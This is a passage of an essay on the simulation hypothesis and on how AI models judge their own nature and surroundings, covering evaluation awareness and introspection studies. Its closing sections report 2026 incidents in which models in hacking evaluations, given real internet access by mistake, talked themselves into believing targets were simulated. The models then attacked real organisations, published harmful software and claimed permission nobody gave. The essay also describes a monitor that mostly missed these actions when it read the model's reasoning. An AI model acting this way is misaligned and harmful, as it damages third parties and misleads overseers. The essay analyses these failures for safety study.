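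The result does make it less attractive to simulate every electron on an ordinary computer. Bostrom replies that simulators could leave the electrons out and make up plausible readings for our instruments. This reply is hard to rebut for most experiments, but in some we could detect an invented result. Suppose we built a large quantum computer and used it to factor a number far too big for any known method on an ordinary computer. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors. To give us the right answer, the simulators would have to find the factors themselves, unless they tampered with our arithmetic or memories.

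In the comments below his post, Aaronson mentions a similar test. He says one could argue that a main scientific reason to build quantum computers is to refute the idea that an ordinary computer is simulating quantum mechanics roughly and as needed. Suppose a fifth of all simulations took this shortcut and could not produce the right factors. If the quantum computer worked, the likelihood ratio for simulation would be 0.8, and a 20% credence in simulation would fall to about 17%. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a quantum computer can fail for many ordinary engineering reasons.

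### The energy bill

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza uses two principles to estimate how much energy a simulation would need. The first is the holographic principle, under which the surface area of a region of space limits how much information the region can contain. The second is that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, and this minimum is lower for a colder computer. Vazza assumes a computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and considers three cases.

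| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| The Earth in full | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | about 2.6 × 10⁵² joules |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

The energy in the first row is about 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe. The energy in the second row is what would be released by converting a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and the simulation would need about as much again at every step.

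For the third row, Vazza looks for the coarsest simulation that would still agree with our experiments. A simulation that only had to match earthquake data could leave out details of the Earth's deep interior smaller than about 100 kilometres. But neutrinos from distant galaxies also pass through the planet, and the most energetic one detected had a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza takes this wavelength as the smallest detail the simulation must include. Setting up this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

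Running the simulation is much harder. To follow such a neutrino, the computer would have to update every bit about 10³¹ times for each simulated second. Vazza treats a black hole as the fastest computer that physics allows, and even that would need between about one million and 100 million years per simulated second. (Vazza prints 14 million for the lower figure, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) A simulated century would take at least 300,000 times the present age of the universe. Aaronson's point about patience applies here too, but it seems unlikely that anyone would wait that long.

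The weak step in Vazza's argument is inferring what the computer must contain from what our instruments record. Physicists simulate a neutrino crossing the Earth by describing it with a few numbers and calculating the chance that it hits something, without dividing the planet into cells as small as the neutrino's wavelength. Vazza allows in a footnote that the simulator would "produce fake data" to keep astronomers busy, but he doesn't explain why it couldn't also produce fake data for a neutrino detector.

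Bostrom's simulators would need far less computation, because they only have to fool the people inside. On his figures, simulating every human brain in history takes at most about 10³⁷ operations, whereas Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs more than 10⁸² for a single second. The two estimates are for different kinds of simulation, so if Bostrom's kind is possible, Vazza's figures aren't evidence against it. Edge and Brown (2026) make a similar objection in a published commentary, which they summarise in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*.

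But Bostrom's proposal would also require computation. A commenter on Aaronson's post asks how a program could give everyone consistent answers without simulating the rest of the universe, and suggests that climate scientists would want such a method. Bostrom's answer is that a superintelligent AI could invent details as people looked, patch up inconsistencies, edit memories or go back to an earlier save point. With enough of these interventions, a simulation could match any observation, so no observation would count for or against it. Nobody has shown how much computation it would take to keep the records of thousands of laboratories consistent for centuries.

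Bostrom also notes that the simulators' physics might allow vastly more powerful computers than ours does. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes by varying six constants of nature, each across 40 orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would make simulating the low-resolution Earth feasible. He didn't check whether any of those universes could contain life. As for universes with entirely different laws, he compares us to conscious creatures in the video game *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never guess that gravity existed.

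This reply leaves open the possibility that we are simulated, but it is open to Birch's objection that our evidence about computers may not apply to the simulators' world. Vazza's results matter most for ancestor simulations, whose makers would share our physics, and even there they exclude only those that need the most computation. Suppose I have a 20% credence that we are simulated, including 2% for a simulation of the whole Earth at Vazza's level of detail, run by people with our physics. If he persuades me to drop that possibility, my credence falls to about 18%.

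### Glitches, messages and silence

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. *Universe creation on a computer* considers the hypothesis that our universe is a program on a digital computer, and argues that it makes predictions and is falsifiable. This depends on the program. The claim that some computer is producing our universe predicts hardly anything, but the more specific claim that the program uses a cubic grid with a spacing of a tenth of a femtometre makes a definite prediction, which observations of cosmic rays have already refuted.

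Bostrom is very sceptical of reported glitches in a simulation. He argues that we should expect such reports in an unsimulated world too, because people often hallucinate, misremember or lie, and that advanced simulators could easily stop us from noticing real glitches. The likelihood ratio of a typical report is therefore close to 1. Beane and colleagues mention a subtler candidate in a footnote. They suggest that the cosmological constant, the small amount of energy in empty space, might be a rounding error that arose when somebody entered zero into the program. But nobody predicted its value from the simulation hypothesis, and a value of exactly zero could have been explained as the program working properly.

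A message from the simulators would be far better evidence. Aaronson says he would have to take notice if the Windows crash screen, the "Blue Screen of Death", appeared across the sky. One of his commenters says that anyone who sees such a thing should go to a mental hospital, which is good advice if only one person sees it. If everyone saw it, and it correctly predicted the next thousand coin tosses, neither madness nor luck would be a plausible explanation, though a prank using very advanced technology might be.

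Suppose that the makers of one simulation in a million would ever send such a message, and that something equally convincing would happen in one unsimulated world in a trillion. Receiving the message would then have a likelihood ratio of a million, enough to raise a credence of 0.1% that the world is simulated to about 99.9%. Because so few simulators would send a message, never receiving one would lower a credence of 20% by only about 0.00002 percentage points.

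The lopsidedness follows from the rules of probability. My credence before I look must equal the average of the credences I might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise it a lot and the other would barely lower it, the first must be very unlikely. The tests physicists have proposed are less extreme, but most are lopsided in the same way.

A message from the simulators would support only some kinds of simulation, because it would show that we weren't in a perfect one. Silence doesn't change the relative odds of a perfect simulation and an unsimulated world. The simulators could also use a message to tell us whether they had meant to create us, and so whether our minds are artificial, which we couldn't learn from a pattern in cosmic rays.

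Aaronson calls a question with no observable consequences "pre-meaningful", meaning that he will listen to an argument that it is meaningful but won't assume that it is. In a debate with him, Chalmers replied that if *we* ran a simulation, we could truly say that the people inside it were simulated, even if they could never find out. So the same claim about us should be meaningful too. Chalmers is right about this. The simulators would have evidence that we lack, and their claim about us could be meaningful even though we don't have that evidence.

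Bostrom thinks that if someone found a reliable test, it might be wiser not to carry it out. He cites Preston Greene's argument that people who discover they are simulated will behave differently from the unsimulated people their makers wanted to study, and that the makers may then shut the simulation down. In Bostrom's view, philosophical arguments don't carry this risk because simulated and unsimulated civilisations would reason the same way and reach the same conclusions.

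## What AI systems conclude about themselves and their surroundings

We can usually check what AI systems conclude about themselves and their surroundings, because we know who made them, what hardware they run on and, in most cases, whether the network around them is real. People who conclude that the world is or isn't a simulation can never look up the answer in this way. The systems' mistakes are instructive even if no computation is conscious, because the only question here is whether their reasoning leads to true conclusions.

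### Where "I am an AI" comes from

The best-studied systems are language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of writing from books and websites. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Whoever deploys the model can add written instructions, which may include its name and maker.

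Such a model will usually say it is an AI if asked. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces where this answer comes from, using two families of small models whose intermediate versions are public. One family, Pythia, was trained on text collected before chatbots were common. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in that text's 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Šekrst sampled 42,500 continuations from a Pythia model, and the speaker called itself an AI in only 62 of them, all by accident. When asked whether it was conscious, the model typically continued the text as a person might, for example as someone discussing meditation.

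The other family, OLMo 2, was first trained on general text that included some conversations with chatbots. The base model often wrote about talking machines but rarely spoke as one, although Šekrst had expected those conversations to be enough to teach it to. After four trillion tokens of general text, it spoke as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations, mostly when it was continuing a story about a chatbot. When asked a direct question, it called itself an AI in only 0.8% of its continuations. The overall share rose to 31% after the model was trained on about 0.65 billion tokens of example conversations. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,700 times per billion tokens in these examples, compared with about 0.3 in the earlier text.

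Even then, the answer depended on how the model was prompted. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished model's share fell from 34% to 5%. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs in the park.

A model that says "I am an AI" is right, but it is repeating what people who knew the answer put into its training, not deducing it. Humans also learn most of what they know about their own origins from other people, since nobody remembers being born. Testimony can give people knowledge, and if a language model can know anything, it can presumably know by testimony that it is artificial. But its statement isn't independent evidence that it is artificial. If the developers had filled the example conversations with "I am a retired dentist", the model would say that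 instead. Šekrst compares such statements to a recording of someone saying that it is raining, which is no evidence of today's weather.

Šekrst focuses mainly on what models say about consciousness, since their trainers did not know whether the models were conscious. The finished OLMo model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that neither the denials nor the claims are evidence of whether the model is conscious. The statement "I am an AI" is more reliable because the trainers knew it was true, although instructions can still override it. *RealityTest* (2026), which examines how models respond when asked whether they are AI, has a separate category for replies that claim to be human.

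### Models that have read nothing recent

If the training text supplies the answer, a model that has never read about chatbots should give a different one. Researchers have recently built models that come close to this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a similar project. Their group's model, Ranke-4B, is smaller, and its texts stop before 1913.

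In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian describes testing talkie before its release by asking 70 copies for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, including physicians, journalists and gentlemen. When the historian asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In a forum post, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model says it is an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised.

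All these questions about talkie's identity encourage it to answer as if it were human. Nobody seems to have published a careful test of how talkie or Ranke-4B responds when simply asked what it is.

It wouldn't be surprising for a model to answer that it is human, because almost every "I" in old books and newspapers belongs to a human or to a character a human invented. A reader with no other evidence might reasonably start out confident that any speaker, including itself, was human. But talkie gives a different profession and home from one copy to the next, so it is probably continuing a familiar kind of text rather than reporting a settled belief about itself. OLMo's diary entries seem to have the same explanation.

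Talkie wouldn't be a clean test even if the question were neutral. Some later text slipped through the filters, and the model picked up details about the Second World War and the United Nations. These don't always show in its answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A bigger problem is that modern models helped train it to converse. Levine and colleagues took its first example answers from sources such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, to judge its replies, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits, and an earlier version came out of the process writing in lists, like a web article. If talkie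 said it was a machine, nobody could tell whether it had reached that conclusion by reasoning or picked it up from the Claude models.

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use models trained on old text as the judges. Such a model would still have the idea of an artificial person, because Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", dates from 1920. The model would be the nearest thing yet to Asimov's Cutie, since it would have to work out its origin from clues, such as never having seen or heard anything, without first being told the answer.

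### Looking inward

A model might also try to discover what it is by introspection. The evidence is mixed on whether models have "privileged access" to their own states, meaning a way of knowing about them that an outsider with the same text would lack. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. This suggests that a model has information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model with the same text can infer a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, just as well as the model itself can.

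In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could notice changes to its internal state. Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text, when it was asked about a particular word, such as "dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that represented that concept. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

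A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't start answering yes, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to say yes to any question. Base models did no better than chance.

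It is less clear what models are detecting when they succeed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to the text they receive, so they may only be noticing that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models aren't merely reacting to noise, because their answers carry up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected, roughly enough to pick the right one out of three. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access to internal states is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

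Even flawless introspection of this kind wouldn't tell a model what it is. Noticing "dust", like noticing a pain, doesn't reveal what the mind is made of. A model that noticed an injected thought would have some evidence that somebody could alter its workings, but surgeons can stimulate a human brain too. Lindsey notes that a model may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is a type of neural network) because of its training, without examining its own architecture. The experiments also tell the model what it is. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) begins by telling it that the researcher studies "transformer-based language models like you". A correct reply about what it is would then show no more self-knowledge than Tomasik's Windows computer shows when it prints that it isn't running a Mac operating system.

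### Telling a test from real use

Developers often put a model in an invented situation to see what it will do. These tests are small, imperfect simulations, and models can often recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. In an earlier study of nine models, by Needham and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of models using tools to carry out tasks.

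Some of this skill may have little to do with spotting a staged situation. In one of the experiments, every model rated real work by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real work by other models, so they were partly reacting to the writer's style. Li and colleagues also asked each model directly whether it was looking at a test, but a model that can answer this question may never raise it unprompted. Models that do raise it don't necessarily act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave in much the same way whether or not they remark that they are in a test.

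A good score is also not enough for a model to know how confident to be, because that depends on how common tests are in its position, which it can't learn from the conversation alone. Suppose 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations look staged to a model. Looking staged then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a test. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the model's credence that a staged-looking conversation is a test should be only about 0.4%. If 99 in 100 are tests, it should be about 99.7%.

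### Three models on the real internet

In 2026, several of Anthropic's models had strong reason to think they were in a test, and they were, but they had been misinformed about their surroundings. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew this. The models went on to break into real organisations' systems.

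Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explained this mainly as an honest mistake, in which the models "believed" that what they had reached was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after reading the records more closely, questioning the models at various points, and replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

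Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation. Early on, it noted that one website's defences looked like those of the real internet, and that if so, its plan would be a real attack and not okay. One step later, it decided that the internet was probably simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine security certificates on its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Its training text presumably ended earlier, and Talkie's answers about the year also reflect what it has read. When real security companies' scanners examined the harmful software Claude had published, it took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

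An unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether its internet was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public resource was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a "sealed replica" of the internet and began attacking neighbouring systems. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This may have been luck, since in replays from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

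Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real. The target had almost the same name as the fictional company, and the model assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When Anthropic stopped the record at various points and asked, 89% of the time the model said the target was real, and 75% of the time it said it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given this permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

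The table shows what made each model stop in replays.

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It is simulated | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan |
| The research model | It is part of a replica, and later, it is a real company | A sentence inserted into its own reasoning saying that the company was real |
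| Claude Opus 4.7 | It is real and part of the exercise | A note saying that access was prohibited |

### Prior belief and motive

A strong initial belief in a simulation was reasonable, because the instructions implied it and in most exercises of this kind the instructions are true. But enough contrary evidence should still overturn it. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its internet is simulated, so the odds that it is real are 1 to 99. It then meets ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 10 to 1, so the model should now be about 91% sure that the internet is real.

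Mythos 5, by contrast, repeatedly took signs of a real internet as signs of an impressive simulation. A good enough simulation could have produced any of them, but that doesn't make them as likely in a simulation as on the real internet. Anyone who assumes it does will treat every likelihood ratio as 1, and if they start out 99% sure they are in a simulation, they will stay 99% sure whatever they see.

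Anthropic checked whether the models could read the evidence correctly by showing it to fresh copies, one piece at a time and without the rest of the record. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated this in its reasoning in only about 1% of cases. For the research model, the figures were 66% for fresh copies and 31% for its reasoning during the investigation. In 75% of replays of that investigation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so its mistake wasn't a fluke.

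These comparisons don't fully separate prejudice from a reasonable prior. The fresh copies hadn't seen the earlier parts of the record, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. Also, Anthropic asked the copies about each piece of evidence, whereas Mythos 5 had often ignored the issue.

Other results are harder to explain by a prior. Anthropic stopped the transcript of Mythos 5's work at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its harmful plan, Mythos 5 admitted in about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never did, although the mounting signs of a real internet should have made a reasonable thinker more likely to admit it. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer. In one exchange, it put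 the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway.

The models' obvious motive for believing they were in a simulation is that the belief let them continue the task. When Anthropic told the research model that it could quit without a penalty if the exercise was broken, the model always quit within four steps of losing its original target. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't need a false belief about its surroundings to continue, because it believed it had permission. I therefore doubt that any of the three models was simply trying to find out where it was.

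However, this may be partly because Mythos 5 tends to continue what it has been doing. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic also found signs inside the network that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded, but calls them inconclusive.

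Because its makers trained it to complete tasks, a designed mind should be suspicious of any conclusion about its surroundings that lets it complete one. The reasoning behind such a conclusion may also mislead others. An AI monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions as dangerous when it read the model's reasoning along with them, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### A replica is not a perfect simulation

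Anthropic later built simulated versions of such exercises and ran several models in them. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. The newer models did this only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The same statement was false on the real internet, much as "nobody made me" is true for a human but false for an artificial duplicate.

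But the models in the copy of the internet didn't have the same evidence as those on the real one. For example, an AI had written some of the supposedly human messages in the copy, and they read that way. The models could in principle have told the two situations apart by observation, but the incidents show that they did so badly. A perfect simulation would contain no such clues, so even an unbiased thinker would do no better than Mythos 5. These incidents don't make it more or less probable that we live in such a simulation.

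The models also used "simulated" in a narrower sense. In a hacking exercise, it implies that there are no real customers and nobody gets hurt, which is why believing the exercise was simulated was so convenient. This doesn't follow if the whole world is a simulation with conscious people in it. On Chalmers's view, the companies in such a world would be real, and breaking into their systems would harm real people.
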